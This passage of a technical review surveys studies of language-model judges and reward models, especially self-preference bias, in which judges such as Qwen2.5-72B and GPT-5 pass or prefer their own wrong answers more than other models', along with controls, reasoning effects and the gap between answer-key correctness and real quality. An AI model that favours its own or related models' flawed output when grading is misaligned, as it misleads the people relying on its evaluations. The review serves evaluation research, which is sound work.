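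The harmful propensity avoids this problem because it covers only the pairs in which the judge's own response was wrong. The strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, did worst on MATH500, where it preferred its own wrong response to a right one in 86% of cases, compared with 73% on MMLU and 63% on MBPP+. Chen and colleagues describe this as overconfidence that grows with ability. The trend is clearest in the Qwen family, whose harmful propensity on MATH500 rises from 57.5% for the 3B model to 86.2% for the 72B model. The four Llama judges score between 29% and 40% on the same dataset and show no steady rise.

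The 86% is also less reliable than it looks because it weights all seven opponents equally, though some probably supplied only a few cases.

On MMLU, the harmful propensity depends heavily on the opponent. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong response in every case where Llama-3.2-1B was right, but in only 20.7% of cases where GPT-4o was right. Ten of the eleven judges had a higher rate against Llama-3.2-1B than against GPT-4o, most by more than 50 percentage points. When a one-billion-parameter model correctly answers a question that a far larger judge got wrong, it has presumably often guessed the letter and made up the explanation. GPT-4o's right answers are more likely to come with a sound argument. A judge that simply favoured its own writing would not be so sensitive to the quality of the alternative.

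### How self-preference distorts a win rate

Roytburg and colleagues connect these rates to the error in a judge's estimate of its own win rate. A is the share of differing pairs in which the judge's response is right. L is how often the judge chooses its own response when that response is right, and H is how often it does so when that response is wrong. H corresponds to the harmful propensity. L differs from the legitimate ratio because L's denominator includes every differing pair in which the judge's response is right, whichever response it chose.

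By its own verdicts, the judge wins a share AL + (1 − A)H of the pairs. Its true win rate is A. The difference is

bias = (1 − A)H − A(1 − L).

The first term is credit the judge gives itself for wrong responses, and the second is credit it fails to give itself for right ones. In the earlier example, A = 0.8, H = 0.5 and L = 0.95, so

bias = 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06.

The judge's verdicts give it a win rate of 86% when the true figure is 80%.

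The two terms can cancel. If L fell to 0.875, the bias would be zero, although the judge would still choose half of its own wrong responses. A judge that ignored authorship and made mistakes in 10% of all pairs would have a bias of 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06. It would underrate itself because it had more right responses to overlook than wrong ones to choose. A net bias near zero is therefore poor evidence of fairness, and Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on H.

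### Someone else's wrong answer

They also argue that H may reflect ordinary bad judging rather than self-preference, because it covers only questions that the judge got wrong, where the judge's verdicts are least reliable. A student who can't solve a problem may also struggle to choose between two worked solutions, even if neither is the student's own.

To separate the two, Roytburg and colleagues start from pairs in which the judge was wrong and the opponent right, and record the probability that the judge gives to its own response. They then find other models that also got the question wrong, and put each of their responses in place of the judge's. The opponent's right response stays the same. The judge now chooses between two responses by other models, so it has none of its own to prefer. The excess is

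(probability of choosing its own wrong response) − (average probability of choosing another model's wrong response).

Suppose the judge gives its own wrong answer of £8.04 a 70% probability when comparing it with the right answer, and gives other models' wrong answers 60% on average. Only the 10-point difference is then attributable to self-preference. A paired t-test shows whether this difference, averaged across questions, is reliably above zero.

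The study applied this control to 37,448 evaluation pairs from nine datasets, including MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and about half of the original findings lost statistical significance. The table gives the harmful rate, the excess that remains, and the number of cases.

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% → 20.0 points (20) | 62.0% → 19.3 points (50) | 25.8% → 10.3 points (45) |
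| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% → 9.4 points (29) | 52.8% → 10.3 points (111) | 45.0% → 6.6 points (73) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4% → −3.8 points (50) | 65.4% → 23.3 points (58) | 38.7% → 9.0 points (63) |
| Gemma-2-27B | 42.7% → 1.4 points (99) | 43.2% → 0.9 points (123) | 41.0% → 8.4 points (65) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9% → −4.7 points (129) | 35.5% → 0.3 points (145) | 29.6% → 1.0 point (107) |

A negative excess means that the judge was less inclined to choose its own wrong response than another model's.

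The control also supports the suspicion about Llama-3.2-1B's right answers on MMLU. Against those answers, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong response a 99.6% probability and other models' wrong responses about 87%, so it would have rejected most of the right answers even if the wrong response had come from another model.

Averaged over all eleven judges, the excess is 2.0 points on MATH500, 4.4 on MBPP+ and 6.9 on MMLU. It is significantly above zero for two judges on MATH500 and for seven on each of the other two benchmarks. Roytburg and colleagues find the MMLU result surprising for a benchmark with definite answers, and suggest that models may have learned a preference for certain styles of persuasion. Style can also influence judgments more on MMLU, because a judge often lacks the fact it needs.

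The headline figure of 89.6% needs some care because it averages percentage reductions, which exceed 100% whenever the excess is negative. Llama-3.2-3B's reduction on MMLU was 167%, which offsets other judges' real self-preference in the average. The control removes nearly all of the apparent self-preference of many weaker judges, but for Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge, it removes only 63% on MATH500, 69% on MMLU and 60% on MBPP+.

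Its 20-point excess on MATH500 is based on only 20 cases. The published p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 30 points, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The excess was positive against all six opponents with available figures.

The control also changes which judges look most biased. On MBPP+, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest harmful rates of the eleven judges but the highest excess, which a developer choosing a judge by harmful rate alone would have missed.

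### Limits of the control

The replacement response has to be wrong, but its error can differ from the judge's. If the judge answered £8.04 and another model answered £9, the judge may reject £9 because that error is more obvious. It may also reach £8.04 again when it works through the sum, and so favour the response with that answer. In both cases the excess would be positive even if authorship had no effect on the judge's choice.

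Roytburg and colleagues tested this by keeping only replacements with the same final answer as the judge's response. Judges' results were mostly in the same direction as before, and they conclude that their findings hold. But the size of the effect changed, with Qwen2.5-72B's average excess over the three benchmarks falling from 12.8 points to 7.9. It was also 7.9 when the replacements came only from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. A good part of the excess that remained after the original control may therefore reflect differences between the wrong answers.

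The control can also hide self-preference. If the replacement comes from a model closely related to the judge, the judge may favour it for the same reasons it favours its own answers. Leaving out models from the judge's family made little difference, though, so the effect doesn't seem large here.

A further piece of evidence concerns the judge's uncertainty. If a judge gives one response a probability p, the entropy of its verdict is

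−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the judge is certain. Across judges and datasets, the entropy on hard questions was closely correlated (0.85) whether the wrong response was the judge's own or another model's. Roytburg and colleagues take this as a sign that the difficulty of the question causes the uncertainty. It is weak evidence against self-preference, because entropy ignores direction. A judge that gave its own wrong response 60% and another model's 40% would have exactly the same entropy in both cases.

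How much the control matters depends on what the judge is used for. On a leaderboard, the excess is the important figure because it measures one model's unfair advantage. If the judge is used to pick correct answers for training, the full harmful rate still matters, because a wrong answer does the same damage whether the judge chose it out of self-preference or confusion.

### Does reasoning first help?

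Chen and colleagues had five judges reason before giving a verdict, which lowered the harmful propensity of all five on all three benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B's rate on MATH500 fell from 56.9% to 19.3% with only about 100 tokens of reasoning per verdict.

They also tested versions of these models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. These versions wrote much more before deciding. The 7-billion-parameter version based on Qwen had a rate of 17.0% on MATH500, using about 840 tokens. These versions judged their own new responses, which contained a different set of mistakes, so the lower rates can't be attributed entirely to longer reasoning.

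Roytburg and colleagues repeated the comparison using their control and reported inconsistent effects. The table gives both studies' figures for Qwen2.5-7B, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Benchmark | Harmful rate, Chen and colleagues | Harmful rate, Roytburg and colleagues | Excess over other models' wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 56.9% → 19.3% | 49.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → 18.9 points |
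| MMLU | 63.6% → 40.4% | 52.8% → 48.1% | 10.3 → −4.8 points |
| MBPP+ | 47.7% → 32.7% | 45.0% → 27.0% | 6.6 → 0.9 points |

The two studies roughly agree on MBPP+ but contradict each other on MATH500. Their scoring rules may explain part of the conflict. When a judge picks a different response in each order, Chen and colleagues record a tie, which adds nothing to the harmful rate, while Roytburg and colleagues average the two orders, which gives about 50%. If reasoning made Qwen2.5-7B less consistent without making it much more accurate, the first rate would fall sharply and the second would hardly move. Publishing the verdict for each order would show whether this happened.

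Roytburg and colleagues report that self-preference on MMLU rises when judges reason. The harmful rate did rise for four of the five judges, but the excess fell for all five. Llama-3.3-70B's harmful rate went from 65.4% to 68.2%, while its excess fell from 23.3 points to 9.7. With reasoning, it chose wrong answers more often in general but favored its own less. Across the three benchmarks, the excess fell in 11 of the 15 comparisons. The excess is the study's preferred measure, so the case for reasoning is better than the study's conclusion suggests.

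On MATH500, the figures for Qwen2.5-7B are based on 29 cases without reasoning and 148 with it. On MMLU, they are based on 111 cases without reasoning and 852 with it. The two sets of cases evidently differ, so some of the changes may come from the questions rather than the reasoning.

More reasoning did not clearly reduce self-preference in newer models either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) varied how much GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet reasoned while checking whether responses had followed precise instructions. They measured self-preference as the rate at which a judge passes its own failures divided by the rate at which it passes those of unrelated models. GPT-5's ratio was 1.7 with low effort and 1.6 with high effort. Claude's accuracy was 84% at its default setting and 92% at every specified level of effort,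 but its ratio was also higher at those levels, about 1.6 instead of 1.0. A judge can therefore become more accurate overall while showing more self-preference, although the confidence intervals are wide enough that reasoning may have had no effect on the ratio.

### Recognition and agreement

If judges favour their own responses because they recognise them, disguising the author should reduce this preference. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested this on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Judges saw each model's chosen option with a short explanation, and the researchers discarded verdicts that changed with the order of the responses. DeepSeek-V3's verdicts gave it a 73% win rate against the other models, compared with a true rate of 66%, while weaker judges underrated themselves.

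In the pairs where the judge was wrong, choosing a response correlated strongly (0.63) with identifying it as its own in a separate test. When the researchers replaced two words in the judge's response with synonyms, judges became slightly better at rejecting their own mistakes. Mistral-Small-24B, for example, chose the right response in 33.5% of these cases, up from 26.8%, and Kimi-K2 in 32.2%, up from 28.8%. Judges reacted much less to the same changes when neither response was their own, and human raters noticed no difference in quality, which suggests that the improvement did not come from the synonyms making the responses worse.

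Mahbub and Feng next had the judge paraphrase the opponent's response, so that both responses were in the judge's own style. This time, harmful self-preference rose. With no difference in style left, the judge presumably chose the response whose answer it agreed with. Such agreement isn't favoritism toward its own writing, and hiding who wrote each response can't remove it, because a judge has to rely on what it believes is true.

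Style still had some independent influence on the judges' choices. When the researchers attached the judge's explanation to the opponent's correct option, and the opponent's explanation to the judge's wrong one, the three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option.

A smaller experiment used the MBPP+ programs from Chen and colleagues. Another model rewrote the judge's faulty programs in a different style while preserving their output on the available tests. As the judge, Llama-3.3-70B then chose GPT-4o's correct program in 50.0% of cases, up from 39.0%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's in 54.5%, up from 22.7%. Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker self-recognition, but their figures for this judge don't fit that explanation well. In the pairs with GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama identified its own program 13.6% of the time before the rewriting and 14.3% after. The new style may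 have made the faults easier to see, or removed something the judge preferred for reasons other than self-recognition.

Roytburg and colleagues also applied their control to QuALITY, with more than 2,000 cases per judge. With the control, Llama-4-Scout still showed 6.5 points of excess self-preference, while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were less likely to choose their own wrong answers than other models'. In the original study, too, only the larger models showed clear harmful self-preference.

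### Larger tests on other checkable tasks

The strongest evidence that self-preference remains after controlling for other factors comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which six models answered questions about medical images from five datasets with reference answers. Each model then judged every wrong answer from all six, one at a time and without being told which model wrote it, giving 122,364 verdicts. A statistical model controlled for each judge's leniency, each question's difficulty and how convincing each model's errors were in general.

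All six judges were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A judge that accepted half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own. Judges also favoured their own right answers, but the advantage was on average 7 points larger for wrong ones.

These results look much worse than those of Roytburg and colleagues, but the tasks are different. The judges in the medical study assessed single answers, so they had no correct alternative for comparison, and they had to interpret an image again. When models answered a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. A judge that misreads an X-ray the same way twice will accept its own error whether or not it recognises the wording. Jin and colleagues don't claim to have identified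 the cause, and shared blind spots are one of the explanations they leave open.

Pombal and colleagues found the largest ratio on LiveCodeBench, where twelve judges had to say whether a program would pass each of its tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failure as a pass when the program was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. A ratio this large can come from a small number of errors. For example, it would be 20 if GPT-5 wrongly passed 20% of its own failures and 1% of unrelated models' failures. GPT-5 made few errors overall, with 97% of its verdicts right, the highest accuracy of the twelve judges.

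GPT-5's failures may also be subtler than other models'. The researchers therefore grouped programs by how often the twelve judges misjudged them and recalculated the ratio in each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three groups and was zero in the easiest. For gpt-oss-120B, an open model also from OpenAI, the overall ratio of 6.0 fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty explains much more of its apparent self-preference than of GPT-5's.

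GPT-5 was also about 12 times as likely to pass gpt-oss-120B's failures as those of unrelated models. Much of its leniency therefore extends to a related model, which suggests shared habits or mistakes more than a preference for its own output. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) supports this interpretation with twelve models from four families. Judges accepted more wrong answers from models that were more similar to them, both within and between families.

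Mahbub and Feng recommend not letting a model judge its own responses. This doesn't protect against a judge that makes the same mistakes as the model it assesses, so a dissimilar judge is a better choice than one from the same family. A panel of judges can also help. When Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5's verdicts on LiveCodeBench with the majority vote of five judges from different families, GPT-5's ratio fell from 20 to 4. The remaining advantage may partly reflect shared mistakes, since the judges' wrong verdicts coincided more often than expected by chance.

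## Where correctness stops standing for quality

A judge's accuracy on differing pairs measures how well it judges quality only if the correct response is also the better one. The best argument for assuming this is the ordering Tan and colleagues propose, which puts instruction-following first, correctness second and style last.

Frick and colleagues similarly assume in PPE that experts would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. But an answer key mainly covers the second of the ordering's three parts. The ordering also treats correctness as all or nothing, which works better for a simple calculation, such as the price of twelve pens, than for a proof or a change to a large program.

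### Choosing between two right answers

Under Tan and colleagues' ordering, style decides between two right responses. Pairs with one right and one wrong response don't test this choice, which Chen and colleagues regard as stylistic preference. As models improve, most of the pairs a judge compares will contain two right responses. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right on 36% of questions, only one on 48%, and neither on 16%. If both models improve to 90%, these shares become 81%, 18% and 1%, and the answer key can check fewer than a fifth of the judge's verdicts.

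An answer key doesn't check a judge's choice between correct responses, but that choice can still affect training. A reward model often picks the best of several responses for another model to imitate. When all of them are correct, the reward model's other preferences determine what the other model learns. Correct solutions can differ in more than style. One may explain a method the reader can reuse, while another skips the only difficult step.

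*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) rates models on the quality of their proofs beyond correctness, and its main ratings compare only correct proofs. When the researchers included incorrect proofs, the Elo ratings of one model, Step-3.5-Flash, moved by 142 to 326 points. A lead of 142 points means winning about 69% of comparisons, and a lead of 326 about 87%. The model's incorrect proofs were apparently shorter and simpler than its correct ones, which changed how its work compared with other models'.

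Keeping every solution with a correct final answer removed only part of this kind of distortion. Gemini-3-Flash gained even more under that rule than with no filter, apparently because the solutions that helped it most reached the right answer without justifying it. A final-answer checker therefore can't reliably select proofs worth comparing on quality.

Judges that score one response at a time often fail to separate two reasonable answers. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judges score pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts, where GPT-4 had preferred one response in each pair. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave both responses the same score in about 42% of cases, and InternLM2.5-20B did so in 69%. A ten-point scale reduced the ties to 27% and 34%. Some of these ties may be fair, since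 GPT-4's preference is only another model's judgment. But scores also bunched near the top of the scale, and when rating the same response repeatedly, even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Suppose the question is to write 16/64 in its lowest terms. One response crosses out the two sixes and gets 1/4. Another divides the top and bottom by 8 to get 2/8, then slips and writes 1/3. The checker marks the first response right and the second wrong, even though the first method would fail on almost any other fraction and the second would usually give the right answer.

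Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, measured how often models reach a right answer through a faulty step. They collected 3,400 solutions, half with right final answers, from twelve Qwen and Llama models. People with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics looked for the first error in each solution, counting a missing justification as an error if it affected the argument.

| Source of the problems | Solutions with right answers | Share of those with a faulty step |
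|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 500 | 51.8% |

These rates may be too low. The researchers consulted up to five annotators per solution and discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed. Among the MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on 92% of the flawless ones but only 59% of the flawed ones, so flawed solutions were probably discarded more often than flawless ones. But the solutions came from 2024 open models, and stronger models may make fewer such errors on problems of this difficulty.

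MATH500 is a random sample of the same test set, so nearly one in five right responses from comparable models would contain a faulty step. The share could be higher in differing pairs, because those come from problems that at least one model got wrong. Suppose a judge reads every derivation perfectly and treats two flawed derivations as equally bad. If 19% of the right responses have a faulty step, it will call a tie on 19% of the pairs and score 81%. A judge that solves each problem and looks only at the final answers will score 100%.

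Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that right answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, also rested on faulty steps more often as the problems got harder. They then tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution, on the 521 right-answer solutions in *ProcessBench* that contained an error. Their own 72-billion-parameter model located the error in 342 of them, or 66%. An older model, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, located it in 14%.

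Choosing a reward model by final answers can favour one that is worse at judging derivations. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on step-by-step labels from three sources, which were people, a language-model judge and Monte Carlo estimation. In Monte Carlo estimation, a model continues the solution eight times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any continuation reaches the right final answer. For each reward model, the table shows how often its choice among eight responses had the right answer, along with its ProcessBench score, which is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions.

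| Source of the step labels | Right answer chosen from eight | Score for finding faulty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two columns rank the reward models in opposite orders, so a researcher who had only the first column would have picked the wrong model for checking a derivation. The differences in the first column are small, though, and a fourth reward model, trained on an older set of Monte Carlo labels, came last on both measures. The two abilities don't have to conflict, since a later 7-billion-parameter model, trained only on examples where the Monte Carlo and language-model labels agreed, did better than all of these on both measures, with 67.6% and 73.5.

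### When the proof is the answer

Stronger models can also get the answer right without being able to prove it. Dekoninck and colleagues compared Gemini-2.5-Pro, o4-mini and o3, three leading models of 2025, on competition problems. The models had similar final-answer accuracy, so ranking them by it would not have shown that only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof, notably fewer than for the other two.

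The obvious remedy is to judge the proofs themselves, but that leaves no short answer for a program to check, so researchers have to decide what counts as correct. *QEDBENCH* (2026) grades university-level proofs by two standards. One follows the textbook definitions of an undergraduate course, and the other lets the writer omit steps that a specialist would find trivial. The same proof can therefore be incomplete by the first standard and correct by the second. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) normally counts a proof as correct only if it earned all seven marks. Accepting proofs with six marks as well changed the measured accuracy of most judges, although the proofs were the same.

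Judges have particular trouble deciding how serious a gap in a proof is. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a judge based on o3 that gave at least 10.8% of proofs too much credit and 12.2% too little, in each case by more than one point. Sometimes the judge treated a false claim that ruined the whole argument as a missing detail and awarded partial credit. It made errors on 28.9% of o3's solutions, compared with 23.3% and 16.9% for the other two sources. The researchers suspect some bias towards the judge's own model. Dekoninck and colleagues' result suggests another possibility, that o3's proofs are harder to grade because more of them reach the right answer without a valid argument.

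Judges can misgrade proofs even when they have a reference solution. The judges in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* had one, but Gemma tended to give too much credit and DeepSeek too little. The researchers chose these models partly because their errors might cancel out in a vote.

Expert grading is expensive, so some researchers use a model's grades as the standard. *QED-Nano* (2026) compared candidate graders with Gemini 3 Pro on solutions to 60 problems, after finding that Gemini's grades were consistent with human judgement. But under this method, a grader that makes the same mistakes as Gemini gets credit for them. Proofs in a formal language would avoid this problem because a program can check every step, but most of the proofs that people ask a judge to read are in ordinary prose.

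### Programs that pass their tests

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared automatic tests with the standards that software maintainers use to decide whether to accept code. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests written by the projects' developers in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 attempts, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use as it stood. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

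Passing attempts were still quicker to repair, by the staff's estimates. A person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair one, compared with 42 minutes across all attempts, which implies about 48 minutes for failing ones. These figures are only indicative, because there were just four passing attempts and the time estimates were rough.

METR (2026) ran a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models as they would review a colleague's work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Because such decisions vary this much, METR divided the models' approval rates by 68%. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's patches,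 its adjusted rate would be 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and the models couldn't respond to criticism, as a human developer would. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the comparison was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and later ones may do better.

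Failing the tests was a much more reliable sign. The maintainers also looked at 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one of those problems. So if one patch passes and another fails, the passing one is seldom worse, and a judge that prefers the failing one is probably wrong. But a judge can be right about every such pair and still be unable to recognise a patch that a maintainer would accept.

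Under Tan and colleagues' ordering, a patch that breaks other code would count as incorrect and an untidy one as badly styled, but a maintainer may reject both. MBPP+ is poorly suited to testing for either problem, because its reference solutions are typically about five lines long and have no surrounding project to break.

### What the prompt asked for

A judge can also lose points by following its instructions. Chen and colleagues scored all three benchmarks on correctness alone, but on MATH500 and MMLU they told their judges to "evaluate the quality of their answers" and to call a tie if the two answers were about equal in quality. On MBPP+, they asked which function was more accurate.

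One response to the MMLU question about the man whose blood calcium falls after thyroid surgery might explain that the parathyroid glands regulate calcium and have lost their blood supply, but name the wrong artery. Another might include a statement that the model can't work out the answer, followed by a guess that happens to be right. This could happen because the models were told to guess when unsure. A medical student would learn more from the first response, and a judge asked about quality could reasonably prefer it, but that verdict would score zero because the first response's final answer is wrong.

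One could fairly reply that the artery was the whole point of the question. A surgeon who relied on the first response would look in the wrong place. The two readers want different things, and the prompt doesn't specify which one the judge should have in mind.

The prompt wording probably doesn't explain why the judges did worse on MBPP+ than on MATH500, since the MBPP+ prompt was the one that matched the scoring. It could explain part of the gap between MATH500 and MMLU. Both used the same wording, but a right answer on MMLU is more likely to be a guess with a poor explanation. Running the same pairs with both wordings would test this. If a judge picks the right response when prompted about accuracy and the wrong one when prompted about quality, it can evidently identify the right answer but gives something else more weight when judging quality.

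### From correctness to users' votes

Frick and colleagues tested whether correctness scores predict anything that users care about. They took nine reward models and used each to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B. The original model first wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became an example to imitate, and another, drawn at random from the ranking, became an example to avoid. The researchers then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, where users compared them without knowing which was which and cast 12,190 votes in six days.

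The nine trained models had ratings from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model they started from. Four rated slightly below the original, although the differences were within the margin of error. Even the best would win only about 55% of comparisons with the original.

The best predictor of these ratings was how often a reward model had agreed with people's past votes on the same site. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 77% between their benchmark and the ratings. Average accuracy on the five correctness benchmarks predicted the ratings less well, with a correlation of 0.60 when calculated from the published scores. The same calculation gives 0.75 for MATH, 0.49 for MMLU-Pro and 0.41 for MBPP+. The MBPP+ figure may be low because of the length cue in PPE's programs.

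Nine reward models are too few to establish that past votes predict better than correctness does. A correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.95, and a correlation of 0.60 has one of about −0.1 to 0.9. Past votes also had a built-in advantage, because the outcome was measured by votes on Chatbot Arena and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts came from there. If voters like long, well-formatted responses, a reward model that scores such responses highly will agree with their past votes and also train a model that wins new ones.

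Frick and colleagues partly tested this with ratings that adjust for the style of the responses. The correlations for past votes then fell slightly, while those for correctness didn't change. This suggests that correctness scores capture something about a reward model that users value apart from presentation.

Older tests can do much worse. Among these nine reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to get lower ratings from users. But the researchers had picked the nine partly for their high RewardBench scores, and when all the candidates score well, the remaining differences may be mostly noise or overfitting to the test.

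A large gain in correctness may also bring only a small gain in agreement with users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 on PPE's MATH pairs with a simple prompt and 0.86 with one that has the judge write its own answer first. The same change raised its agreement with human votes from 65.3% to 67.3%. Votes are noisy, which shrinks any real difference, but noise alone is unlikely to have reduced a 23-point gain to two points. Many Chatbot Arena prompts have no answer that a judge could work out in advance.

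### Tasks without an answer key

Chen and colleagues give two reasons to expect that their findings on self-preference extend to subjective tasks. First, the likely causes of self-preference, such as a model's familiarity with its own style, belong to the model and don't disappear when the task changes. Second, subjective tasks often have parts that can be checked, such as the factual claims in a persuasive essay and the consistency of its argument.

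The second reason is partly right. If an essay on the First World War dates the assassination of Franz Ferdinand to 1915, a judge should notice, and its record on factual questions is some evidence of whether it will. But if that essay also makes a much better argument than the essay it is compared with, the judge has to decide how much the date matters. Differing pairs from MMLU cannot show whether it weighs the error against the argument sensibly. A poem or short story may contain almost nothing to check.

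Reference answers can also make judges worse at assessing responses to open-ended requests, as they did for some of Subramanian's judges on RewardBench 2. A judge that compares every response with one reference answer may penalise a good response for being different.

Chen and colleagues also hope to rely on strong models to judge tasks that are too hard for people to mark cheaply, and to concentrate human review on the kinds of task where a model is known to perform poorly. But identifying those kinds of task is difficult without marked answers. Evidence from easier questions helps only if it also holds for harder ones.

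*ProcessBench* can test part of that assumption because its problems range from grade school to olympiad level. The table gives the share of flawed solutions in which each judge located the first error, as reported by Zhang and colleagues.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 88.9% | 83.5% | 80.2% | 74.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.5% | 43.3% | 31.0% | 28.2% |
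| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 54.4% | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.8% | 46.3% | 38.7% | 36.6% |

The reasoning model o1-mini was the best judge at every level, which supports Chen and colleagues' advice to choose a strong model. The ranking of the other three changed with difficulty. Llama-3.3-70B was second on grade-school problems but last on the hardest ones, where it missed more than 70% of the errors and accepted 90.5% of the flawless solutions, so it mostly approved what it judged there. GPT-4o found more of the errors than Llama did but also rejected about a third of the flawless solutions. Anyone who tested these judges only on GSM8K would have expected far better results from all of them and might have picked the wrong one.

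Human judgments also become a weaker standard as problems get harder. The annotators for ProcessBench found olympiad problems difficult even though they only had to check solutions, and they hesitated so much that the researchers gave them reference solutions. On Omni-MATH, the first three annotators agreed on fewer than half of the flawed solutions kept in the benchmark. The benchmark leaves out solutions on which experts could not agree, and judges probably find those harder too.
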